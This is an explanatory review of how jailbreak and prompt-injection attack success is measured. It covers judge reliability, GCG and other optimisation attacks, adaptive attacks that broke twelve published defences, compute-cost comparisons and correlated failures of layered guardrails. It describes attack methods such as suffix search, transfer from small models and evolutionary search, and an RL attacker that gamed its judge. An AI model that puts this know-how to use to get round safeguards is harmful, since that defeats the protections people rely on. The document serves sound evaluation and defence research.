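Some early attack success rates were too high and others were too low. Many of the high rates came from a scoring rule that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and stricter judges have since lowered the figures for GCG. Researchers published low rates as evidence that a defence worked, but many of these came from attacks that were not adapted to that defence. Attackers who do adapt have since achieved higher success rates against many supposedly robust models.

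### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Searching a reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same reply. However, this rule counts gibberish as a successful jailbreak, as well as replies that repeat the question or answer a different one. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared the rule with human judgement. Five people rated 1,361 replies from four models on a scale from 0 (not jailbroken at all) to 1 (fully jailbroken). The prompts used 17 jailbreak methods.

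On average, refusal matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than people did, which is nearly half the scale. It also ranked the jailbreak methods poorly. On GPT-3.5, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

Part of the reason is that jailbreaks which stop a model refusing also tend to make its answers worse. Souly and colleagues tested this where refusals were not an issue. They gave jailbreak prompts to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and applied the same methods to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the methods that drew the fewest refusals from safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers. So a researcher who counts only refusals may give the highest scores to attacks that leave the model unable to give useful answers.

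### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 13B as a judge. It reads the requested behaviour and the reply, and decides whether the tested model did what was asked or clearly tried to. Code that doesn't run still counts, because they wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its ability.

HarmBench also tested candidate judges on three kinds of reply that are hard to classify: replies that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request. Many of the judges used in earlier papers did badly. Under refusal matching, changing the number of tokens the model could write shifted success rates by up to 30%, presumably because a longer reply has more room for a refusal phrase. HarmBench fixes this number at 512.

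StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built, asks a language model whether the reply is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The score is then

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Both judges came within about 0.01 of the average human rating in the comparison above.

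The HarmBench judge measures whether the safeguards failed, while the StrongREJECT judge measures whether the attacker got anything useful. A weak model that readily writes broken code therefore does badly on HarmBench but looks fairly safe on StrongREJECT. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish apples-to-oranges comparisons from measurements with low validity. Comparing a HarmBench rate with a StrongREJECT rate is apples-to-oranges, while refusal matching has low validity.

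### Ten replies under three rules

Suppose a bakery trains its chatbot to refuse requests for its quince tart recipe. An attacker tries one attack on ten differently worded requests and gets the following replies. (All the replies and scores are fictional.)

| Reply | No stock refusal phrase | Clear attempt to comply | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't share that recipe." | No | No | 0 |
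| "That one stays in the family." | Yes | No | 0 |
| "You would like our quince tart recipe." | Yes | No | 0 |
| "Sure! Tart the oven quince quince of" | Yes | No | 0 |
| A good recipe for banana bread | Yes | No | 0 |
| "Put some quinces in pastry and bake." | Yes | Yes | 0.375 |
| A detailed recipe with salt instead of sugar | Yes | Yes | 0.375 |
| The recipe without the oven temperature | Yes | Yes | 0.75 |
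| The complete recipe | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "I'm sorry, I shouldn't", then the complete recipe | No | Yes | 1 |

The attack succeeds 80% of the time under refusal matching, 50% under a rule like HarmBench's, and 30% if success means a StrongREJECT score above 0.5. The salty recipe counts as a success under the HarmBench-like rule because it is clearly an attempt. A StrongREJECT judge might give it 4 for being specific and 1 for being convincing. These rescale to 0.75 and 0, and their average of 0.375 is below the 0.5 threshold.

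Refusal matching also misses one success, the last reply, which apologises and then provides everything requested. If the ten replies were ten attempts at a single request, and one success were enough, all three rules would give a success rate of 100%.

### GCG under stricter judges

In their 2025 re-evaluation of GCG, Tan and colleagues also scored the attacks on the two small models by refusal matching, which gave success rates of 93.3% on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 68.7% on Llama-3.2-1B. With GPT-4o as the judge, these rates fell to 62.6% and 39.9%, so about a third of the apparent successes disappeared on Qwen and about two-fifths on Llama. For gpt-oss-20b they used only GPT-4o, because the model's visible reasoning rarely contains a stock refusal phrase, which made refusal matching useless.

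The choice of judge also changed which attack looked better. Tan and colleagues tested a variant of GCG on Llama-3.2-1B. It scored 73.6% under refusal matching, an apparent gain of five points over ordinary GCG. With GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 37.8%, which was slightly below ordinary GCG but within the margin of error.

Even these stricter figures may be somewhat high. The judging prompt that Tan and colleagues print contains the model's reply but not the original request, so GPT-4o could not check whether the reply answered it.

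Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found even larger drops. They ran GCG on 50 AdvBench requests for 250 steps, half the original number. They scored the replies by refusal matching, with a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences, and with a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions, where a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

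| Model | Refusal matching | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions | StrongREJECT instructions, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 34% | 4% | 18% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 36% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 24% | 28% | 0% |

The last column matters most for Vicuna, which gave a useful answer to 24% of the requests without any attack. GCG raised that by only ten percentage points, so most of its 90% score under refusal matching had little to do with the attack.

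Refusal matching inflated another attack's score even more than GCG's. That attack, which translates requests into languages with little training data, ranked first of eight under refusal matching, at 96.0%, but last under the StrongREJECT instructions, at 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

### More tries and imperfect judges

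As with BEAST's five replies per prompt, extra tries raise the success rate, so a fair comparison needs the same number for each attack. If each reply has an independent probability p of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful reply in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B each of their 50 requests 100 times, with no attack and with the default sampling settings of Ollama, a popular program for running models. Under the StrongREJECT instructions, at least one reply succeeded for 50% of the requests, well above GCG's 18% with a single reply. The figure was 100% with refusal matching and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

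Some of those successes may be the judge's mistakes, because picking the best of many replies also favours replies the judge has scored wrongly. If a judge mistakenly counted 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its errors were independent, it would make at least one such mistake in a set of 100 harmless replies about 63% of the time.

Judges do make such errors. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on 400 replies. StrongREJECT's method agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The best was JADES, a newer judge that breaks each request into smaller questions, which agreed 92.3% of the time. It still counted 5.8% of the attacks that people had marked as failed as successes. That is accurate enough to distinguish an attack that works 60% of the time from one that works 20%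 of the time, but not to measure attacks that rarely work. If an attack really worked 2% of the time, a judge with that error rate would report nearly 8%, even if it caught every real success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many language-model judges did little better than random guessing when the attack or the target model differed from those used to validate them. Optimisation attacks are likely to cause this problem because they can make the target model produce distorted text that no judge saw in training. Reading a sample of the replies by hand is still the best protection against such scoring errors.

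### When the attacker is too weak

Carlini and colleagues showed that the methods before GCG had low success rates partly because they searched poorly, and it soon became unclear whether low success rates for GCG had the same cause.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, R2D2, to resist GCG. During training, GCG kept improving a pool of 180 test prompts against the current version of the model, and the model learned to refuse them. GCG's success rate on the finished model was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently from GCG, so Mazeika and colleagues suggested that developers might need to train against several kinds of attack.

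Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) report in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that random search, guided by output probabilities and adapted to each model, succeeded on all 50 test requests against many models, including R2D2. They call an attack adaptive if it is designed for a specific defence.

Their scoring was strict, counting an attack as a success only if GPT-4 gave the reply ten out of ten. They also read the replies and found that GPT-4 was wrong less than 5% of the time on every model except Claude 2.1, where it was wrong about 20% of the time. With 50 requests, a 100% success rate is consistent with a true rate as low as about 93%. The 5.9% and 100% figures for R2D2 come from different requests and judges, but that can't plausibly explain a gap this large.

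On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first version of the attack never worked, a stronger version worked on half of the requests, and the final version worked on all of them. A tester could easily have stopped after the first version and reported a success rate of zero.

### Twelve defences, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this kind. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked each of 12 published defences with methods they thought likely to break it. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

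Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model on example attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most aim to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and two aim to stop jailbreaks.

All the attacks follow the same loop as GCG and BEAST: propose candidates, score them, select the best and update the search. The attacks run this loop in four different ways.

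- Gradient search used GCG, and only against one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trained a language model to write better attacks from the scores of its earlier ones.
- Evolutionary search had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts so far, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- Human testing was an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Each defence faced one or two of these attacks. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The most resistant defence, a filter called PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

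Nasr and colleagues also compared their evolutionary search with a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The table gives some of the results.

| Target | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B (Llama-3.3 retrained to resist injection) | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
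| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON (a secret check) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

Retraining made Llama seven times safer against the fixed attack. Against the search, it lowered the success rate by four points, and the attacker needed about 23 more queries. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, which had no added defence, but the search succeeded in three-quarters of cases.

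Knowing how a defence works helps attackers, though they may not need to know. Against MELON on Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

People and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search.

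Testing with a stronger attacker also requires a better judge. In one experiment, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, although the higher score was little evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

Newer models may resist attacks better. In the 2026 benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), language models attacked agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time on their first message and 8.3–19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from adapting, since 15 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time.

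### The defenders' side

Adaptive tests are demanding for the people who build defences. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics card for GCG to produce one test case against a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, producing one test case for each of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours would take more than five days on one card. Most academic groups cannot afford to run a contest with hundreds of participants. Automation should make adaptive testing less demanding. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote attack algorithms that beat more than 30 published ones under a fixed compute budget.

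The results are also hard to reproduce and compare. A custom attack's success depends on its designer's skill, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences, because the tests differed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, add that companies often update their models without announcing it, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system. They also point out that a defence will look perfect if it blocks every reply the judge would classify as harmful, because the judge will never record a successful attack.

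Defenders can fairly object that some tests give the attacker too many advantages. Nasr and colleagues gave their search access to the filters' confidence scores, which a real service could hide, and put no practical limit on computing power. They asked whether a defence could be broken at all and left open how much effort it would take. A defence that takes days of computing time to break fails their test but might still deter most people. Nasr and colleagues themselves say filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

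Their main reply is that security researchers normally assume the attacker knows how a system works, since designs leak and attackers can experiment. The contest partly supports this. Nobody told the participants which defence they faced, or even that there might be one, and they still got through. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which an outside attacker usually can't.

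### What a low success rate can show

If a fixed attack rarely works and the judge is sound, the attack poses little threat to that model at that budget. This is useful to know because many attackers will only copy published methods, and a developer can run the same test on each new version to check that an old weakness hasn't returned. A small test limits even this conclusion, since no successes in 50 tries is still consistent with a true success rate of about 6%.

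A low success rate for one attack doesn't limit what other attacks could achieve. Souly and colleagues found that GCG suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o, possibly because OpenAI had trained the newer model against them. Yet when they took the best of 37 jailbreak methods for each request, GPT-4o's average StrongREJECT score was 0.95 out of 1, so GCG's failure on its own was almost no evidence of how safe the model was. Taking the best of 37 inflates the score a little, for the same reason as taking the best of 100 replies.

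High attack success rates are easier to interpret than low ones, because a single attack that works under a sound judge proves a weakness. Failed attacks cannot prove that a model has no weaknesses, but they are stronger evidence of robustness when the testers knew the defence, tried several kinds of search, and showed that the same attacks succeed with the defence switched off.

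## 2026: comparing attacks by what they cost

Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers could break most of the 12 defences they tested, but not whether the attacks would be worth the effort. Security engineers normally also consider a system's work factor, which is the computing effort an attacker needs to break it. For example, anyone could in principle break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying every key, but this could take about 3 × 10^38 attempts, so the weakness doesn't matter in practice.

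*Risk Under Pressure*, released in June 2026 by Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, measures how much computation an attack needs to reach a given success rate. Papers on language models more often report the success rate after a fixed number of steps or queries.

### Steps, queries, minutes and fees

A step is one pass through an attack's main loop, and GCG tests more candidates per step than BEAST. GCG runs 12.5 times as many steps as BEAST (500 versus 40), but it tests about 29 times as many candidates as BEAST does with k = 15.

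Query counts are also hard to compare. Ehghaghi and colleagues limited every attack to ten queries, but for GCG they counted only the ten prompts to which the model wrote a full reply. Between those prompts, the search could test another 1,152 candidates (nine rounds of 128). A hosted service would count each candidate as a query, so a limit of ten, which some tests of fact-checkers use, would end the search in its first round.

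GPU minutes depend on the graphics card and on how well the program uses it. A card can test GCG's candidates in parallel, but it has to generate a reply one token at a time, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. Fees depend on a company's price list. Sadasivan and colleagues paid $10.25 for GPT-4 to run a rival attack on 50 requests, about 20 cents each, with the search cut off after two minutes.

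An attacker who has the weights can test candidates without anyone else seeing them, and is limited by computing time. When an attacker uses an API (the interface through which programs use a hosted model), the provider does the computing, but it charges for each call, may cap the number of calls, and may ban a customer who keeps sending suspicious requests. This attacker will usually run out of queries before computing time. Someone who optimises a suffix on an open model and then sends it to a closed one is limited first by computing time and then by queries.

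### The three attacks side by side

The table shows one full run of each attack on one input, with BEAST at k = 15 and PromptAttack trying all nine edits. The last row is in TFLOPs (trillions of additions and multiplications) for a target with 8 billion parameters.

| | GCG | BEAST | PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Wrong label |
| Access | White-box | Score | Text-only |
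| Gradient passes | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidates tested | 256,000 | 8,775 | Up to 9 |
| Calls that return text | 1, for the final reply | 1, for the final reply | Up to 19 |
| Attacker's hardware | GPU with room for the model and its gradients | One GPU with 24 to 48 GB of memory | An ordinary computer |
| Constraint on the text | 20 tokens of any kind | 40 tokens that the model might itself have written | Must pass the word-change and BERTScore limits |
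| Computation | About 165,000 | About 9,000 | About 90 |

The computation figures for GCG and BEAST come from *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), which puts one step against Llama 3.1 8B at 330 TFLOPs for GCG and 220 for BEAST. The PromptAttack figure is a rough estimate that assumes 300 tokens for each of its 19 calls. PromptAttack needs far less computation than the other two, but it can't replace them because it has a different goal.

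GCG and BEAST do have the same goal, so for them the comparison means more. Beyer and colleagues ran both on 100 HarmBench requests, with GCG limited to 250 steps. Against Llama 3.1 8B, GCG used about nine times as much computation as BEAST and succeeded on 32% of requests, compared with 21%. When they drew 50 replies to each attacked prompt and counted the worst, the rates rose to 65% and 52%. Those 50 replies cost about 190 TFLOPs, less than one more step of either search. (People confirmed only 54–59% of the successes they checked, so all four rates are probably too high.)

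### Counting the operations

Boreiko and colleagues had already measured an attacker's compute budget in floating-point operations (FLOPs), a count that doesn't depend on hardware. A FLOP is one addition or multiplication. For each token, a standard model uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass over L tokens through a model with N parameters takes about 2NL FLOPs. The backward pass that produces gradients takes about twice as many.

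Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG with 128 candidates per step, a quarter of the usual number, and charged the gradient as three more forward passes. They also counted the model's reply and the judge that reads it:

cost of a step = (128 + 3) × 2NL + 2NR + 2MJ

Here L is the length of the prompt with its suffix, R the length of the reply, M the judge's parameter count, and J the number of tokens the judge reads. The judge has 8 billion parameters. For a target of the same size and typical lengths from the paper, one step costs:

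| Part of the step | Calculation | TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and 128 candidates, 100 tokens each | 131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 | 210 |
| Reply of 250 tokens | 2 × 8 billion × 250 | 4 |
| Judge reading 2,000 tokens | 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 | 32 |
| Total | | 246 |

The search accounts for 85% of this. An attack that only sends a prompt and reads the reply needs just the last two parts, which use 36 TFLOPs, most of it for the judge.

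FLOPs depend somewhat on the program. The formula gives 1.6 TFLOPs per candidate, while Beyer and colleagues' figure for a 512-candidate step works out to about 0.6. Most of the difference is probably because their count allows for caching, which means storing the results for the unchanged start of the prompt instead of recomputing them every time.

### Risk-compute curves

To draw a risk-compute curve, Ehghaghi and colleagues limited an attack to one attempt per request, then two, and so on up to ten. For each limit, they plotted the share of requests on which the attack succeeded (the risk) against the average computation used per request. An attack stops at its first success, so easy requests use less computation than hard ones.

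Suppose an attacker tries four requests, and each attempt uses 10 TFLOPs of compute. One request succeeds on the first attempt, one on the second, and one on the third, while the fourth never succeeds.

| Attempts allowed | Risk | Total spent | Average per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 70 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 90 | 22.5 |

The main summary figure is the compute to 50% risk, which is 17.5 TFLOPs here. The compute per success is higher, at 35 TFLOPs, because the attacker has used 70 TFLOPs by that point and succeeded twice.

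### Ten models and three attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues used ten open models from three families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tested 200 HarmBench requests and repeated every run with ten random seeds. Besides GCG, they used a template attack, which puts the request into ready-made wording, and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. The table leaves out PAIR, whose cost to 50% was always higher than the template attack's. It also leaves out the tenth model, which they used only to test transfer.

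| Model | GCG: TFLOPs to 50% | GCG: success within ten attempts | Template: TFLOPs to 50% | Template: success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, before chat training | 59.3 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| Tulu3-8B, trained on example answers | Not reached | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| Tulu3-8B, then on preferences | 521.2 | 52% | 40.9 | 67% |
| Tulu3-8B, then on checkable tasks | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |
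| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B, extra safety training | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

The template attack took the least effort on every model. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 50% success with about a seventeenth of the effort GCG needed. A model's work factor is the effort required by the best available attack, so the high effort GCG requires is weak evidence of security if another attack breaks the same model with much less.

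Later training didn't always make a model harder to attack. Among the Tulu3 models, the one trained only on example answers was harder to break than the models from the two later stages. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to break with the template attack but much easier to break with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this training used adversarial prompts in ordinary language and so didn't prepare the model for GCG's odd strings. That seems plausible, though they did not test it.

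The protection also varied by category of harm. For the safety-trained Qwen3 model, the template attack's cost to 50% was highest for harassment and lowest for cybercrime, with about a fivefold difference between them. The models ranked in almost the same order on a second benchmark, but the two benchmarks share some requests, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

### Model size and transfer

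GCG's cost to reach a 50% success rate rose about 20-fold from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, while the template attack's rose 2.8-fold. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a model's size protects it much better against expensive attacks than against cheap ones.

Much of this difference comes from how compute is counted. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each candidate takes about 14 times as much compute to test, even if the search needs no more steps. Most of the template attack's compute goes to the judge, which stays the same size. Beyer and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing FLOPs by the number of parameters when they compare models. Success rates are a better guide to the effect of size. Within ten attempts, GCG's success rate fell from 99% to 73%, and the template attack's only from 99% to 94%. The larger model is therefore harder to fool,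 but by much less than a factor of 20.

An attacker can avoid the higher compute requirement by searching for suffixes on a small model and transferring them to a larger one. One search step on a model with 0.5 billion parameters takes about 13 TFLOPs, a sixteenth of the compute needed on an 8-billion-parameter model. Suffixes transferred to Qwen3-8B succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of those in the second benchmark. Success levelled off after the first few attempts, so more searching of the same kind would probably not have helped much. The paper is inconsistent about the source of these suffixes, which is a Tulu3 model in the description of the set-up but Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results.

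### Entries smaller than one step

Some results are lower than the formula seems to allow. For the Tulu3 model without chat training, GCG reaches 50% with 59.3 TFLOPs, about a quarter of the compute one step uses.

Part of the explanation is that the first attempt involves no search. According to the paper's appendix, the program first tests the starting row of exclamation marks, which requires only a reply and a judgement, or about 36 TFLOPs. If half the requests had succeeded on this first test, the entry would be about 36. If fewer than half had, more than half would have needed a search step at 210 TFLOPs, and the average would be well over 100. The entry of 59.3 fits neither case. It could have been interpolated between two measured points, but the paper's definition doesn't mention this.

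The template attack's 8.2 TFLOPs on Qwen2.5-0.5B is harder to explain, since one judgement should take 32. According to the appendix, the program shortens the request and reply to at most 2,500 characters in total before the judge reads them. With the instructions included, the judge probably reads closer to 1,000 tokens than the 1,800–2,200 stated in the paper, but even 1,000 tokens would take 16 TFLOPs. It is unclear exactly what the entries include. Differences of a few TFLOPs therefore mean little, but a gap as wide as the one between 22.8 and 399.7 is unlikely to be an artefact.

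The paper's second summary measure, average efficiency, has a similar problem. Ehghaghi and colleagues present it as risk gained per TFLOP, but the printed formula divides an area (risk times compute) by compute, which gives an average risk.

The judge can also cause researchers to underestimate the effort an attack needs, because the count stops at the first reply it labels unsafe. In one published example, PAIR turned a request about pirated downloads into a question about how to share open-source software. The model gave a harmless answer, but the judge, which was given the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, recorded a success.

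### What the figures leave out

Ten attempts is about a fiftieth of a normal GCG run. The search tests at most 1,152 candidates instead of the usual 256,000. Each step changes one token, so at least 11 of the 20 starting exclamation marks are still there at the end. "Not reached" in the table therefore means only that GCG didn't get to 50% in this short run. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports that success rates rise smoothly as attackers spend more compute, so longer runs would probably have raised many of these figures. The attack was also weaker than the original because its target was a fixed opening phrase that didn't repeat the request, although Zou and colleagues had found that repeating it worked best.

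The method also counts a separate search for each request, although a universal suffix can be optimised once and reused. At the rate Beyer and colleagues give for GCG, optimising one suffix on 25 requests for 500 steps would take at most about 4 million TFLOPs. This equals 25 separate full runs, so the shared suffix takes less compute overall from the 26th request onwards. Over a million uses, it averages about 4 TFLOPs per use, roughly the compute required to generate one reply.

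The FLOP count leaves out human work. The template attack needs few FLOPs partly because other people had already written the templates. In the original GCG study, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the attack had failed against GPT-3.5, and the attack then succeeded on nearly all of them. This rewording adds almost no FLOPs, but it would be the main expense for someone with thousands of requests.

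FLOPs are an even poorer measure for an attacker who uses an API, because they pay the provider's price and not the cost of the computation. A ban may be the biggest obstacle, because it could end the attack after three attempts, however little computation each one took. A provider can therefore make attacks harder by banning attackers, without changing the model.

### Whether a higher cost is a defence

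Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require too many resources to be worthwhile, since perfect robustness is unrealistic. Boreiko and colleagues are more wary of defences that work only by increasing the computation an attack needs. They compared two perplexity filters, their own based on token pairs and another based on the model's probabilities, on 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, using a random-search attack adapted to each. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests with either filter, but the second raised the median computation required from about 52,000 TFLOPs to 234,000. A researcher with a fixed compute budget might have stopped early and concluded that the second filter was safer.

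Both positions are reasonable, depending on how much computation an attack needs. If a data-centre graphics card manages about 100 TFLOPs per second in practice, 234,000 TFLOPs takes around 40 minutes, and the 399.7 TFLOPs that GCG needs against Qwen2.5-7B takes four seconds. That might matter to someone attacking thousands of requests separately, but it would hardly deter anyone who wanted one answer. A defence that relied on computation alone would have to make every known attack need many thousands of times more of it, and none of the models in these experiments comes close.

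## 2023 to 2026: why a result for one model does not carry over to a system

Most of the success rates so far describe a single model, sometimes with one defence added. People usually use that model inside a larger product, which may fail more often than the model alone, or much less often. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broad version of this point in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. In one of their examples, a phishing email can read like any other work email because the harm is in the web page it links to, which the model has no access to. Developers can therefore make a model refuse to write phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

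That example involves no jailbreak, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to adversarial inputs. A narrower argument applies to optimisation attacks. It is mostly arithmetic and depends on what the extra stages do. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Xunguang Wang, Zhenlan Ji and colleagues distinguish static guardrails, which inspect text and can block it but not change it, from dynamic ones, which alter the input. A paraphraser changes what the model reads, and so does a retriever that adds documents to the prompt.

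### Filters that can only block

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes a common layout with one filter before the model and another after it, so an attack has to get past all three stages. Wang, Ji and colleagues likewise count an attack on a guardrail as successful only if the guardrail allows the text and the judge finds the response harmful. They report how often attacks pass the guardrail separately from the attack success rate, because the model may still refuse a prompt that gets past a filter.

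Suppose a tester has 1,000 attack prompts and tries them on each part separately. The input filter passes 100 of them. The model, with no filters, complies with 900 and refuses 100. The output filter is run on all 1,000 replies and passes 100. The system's failure rate depends on how many of the same prompts pass the input filter, get the model to comply, and produce a reply that passes the output filter.

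| How the results overlap | Prompts that beat all three stages | System's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The three results are independent | 9 | 0.9% |
| Both filters pass the same 100 prompts, and the model complies with all of them | 100 | 10% |
| The output filter passes only the model's 100 refusals | 0 | 0% |

The first row multiplies the three rates: 10% × 90% × 10%. The last row is plausible because an output filter isn't meant to block refusals. A tester who knew just the three rates could say only that the system fails on between 0% and 10% of these prompts.

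The same limits, called Fréchet bounds, apply to any set of stages. The system can't fail more often than its best stage. With two stages, it also can't fail less often than the sum of their failure rates minus 100%, but that number is usually below zero, which makes it no help. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both make the same mistake 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if they are not.

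The rates do multiply exactly if the tester measures each stage only on what reaches it:

failure rate = P(input filter passes) × P(model complies, given that) × P(output filter passes, given both)

But the tester can only get these figures by running the prompts through the stages in order, which is a test of the system.

### How often the stages fail together

For two filters that read the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the chance that an attack gets past both as

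P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the filters' failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each filter fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when ρ is 0 and 10% of the time when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the independent figure.

The usual case for adding more layers assumes that ρ is close to 0. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this assumption explicit. In its example, a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, while ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If all ten always failed together, the risk would be 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

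Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

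This is only indirect evidence about filters. A filter has two possible answers, so two filters that are both wrong always agree, and it matters more how often they are wrong about the same input. Gorbett and colleagues measured this for pairs drawn from 15 open models that judged whether claims were true, reading each verdict from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the verdicts, this share rose slightly. More than half of the overlap came from the p₁p₂ term, which depends only on how accurate the models are. A developer may therefore gain more by choosing a more accurate second checker than by choosing one from another company.

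Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding a second similar one. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two language-model checkers that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. One such checker combined with a set of fixed rules came close to the rate expected for independent errors.

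None of these experiments included an attacker searching for inputs that would beat both checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed included one, and they point out that people use "fail together" to mean different things. Researchers often attack each defence separately and check whether the same requests get through, although a different prompt succeeds each time. The formula requires the rate at which a single prompt gets past both defences. A company running the system needs to know how often an attacker succeeds against the whole system. None of these rates determines the others. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version of their work confused requests with prompts.

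They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and attacked each one separately with a genetic search that knew about it. Leaving out one strong guard model, the correlation between any two safeguards in which requests got through was between 0.49 and 0.65. This looks like a serious shared weakness, but two runs of the same attack with no safeguards at all had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. (On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded too rarely for a clear comparison.)

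The same experiment shows that testing safeguards separately can underestimate how many requests get past the whole system. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each of the six weaker safeguards separately, and 47% of requests got past all six. When they attacked the six as one system, 57% got through.

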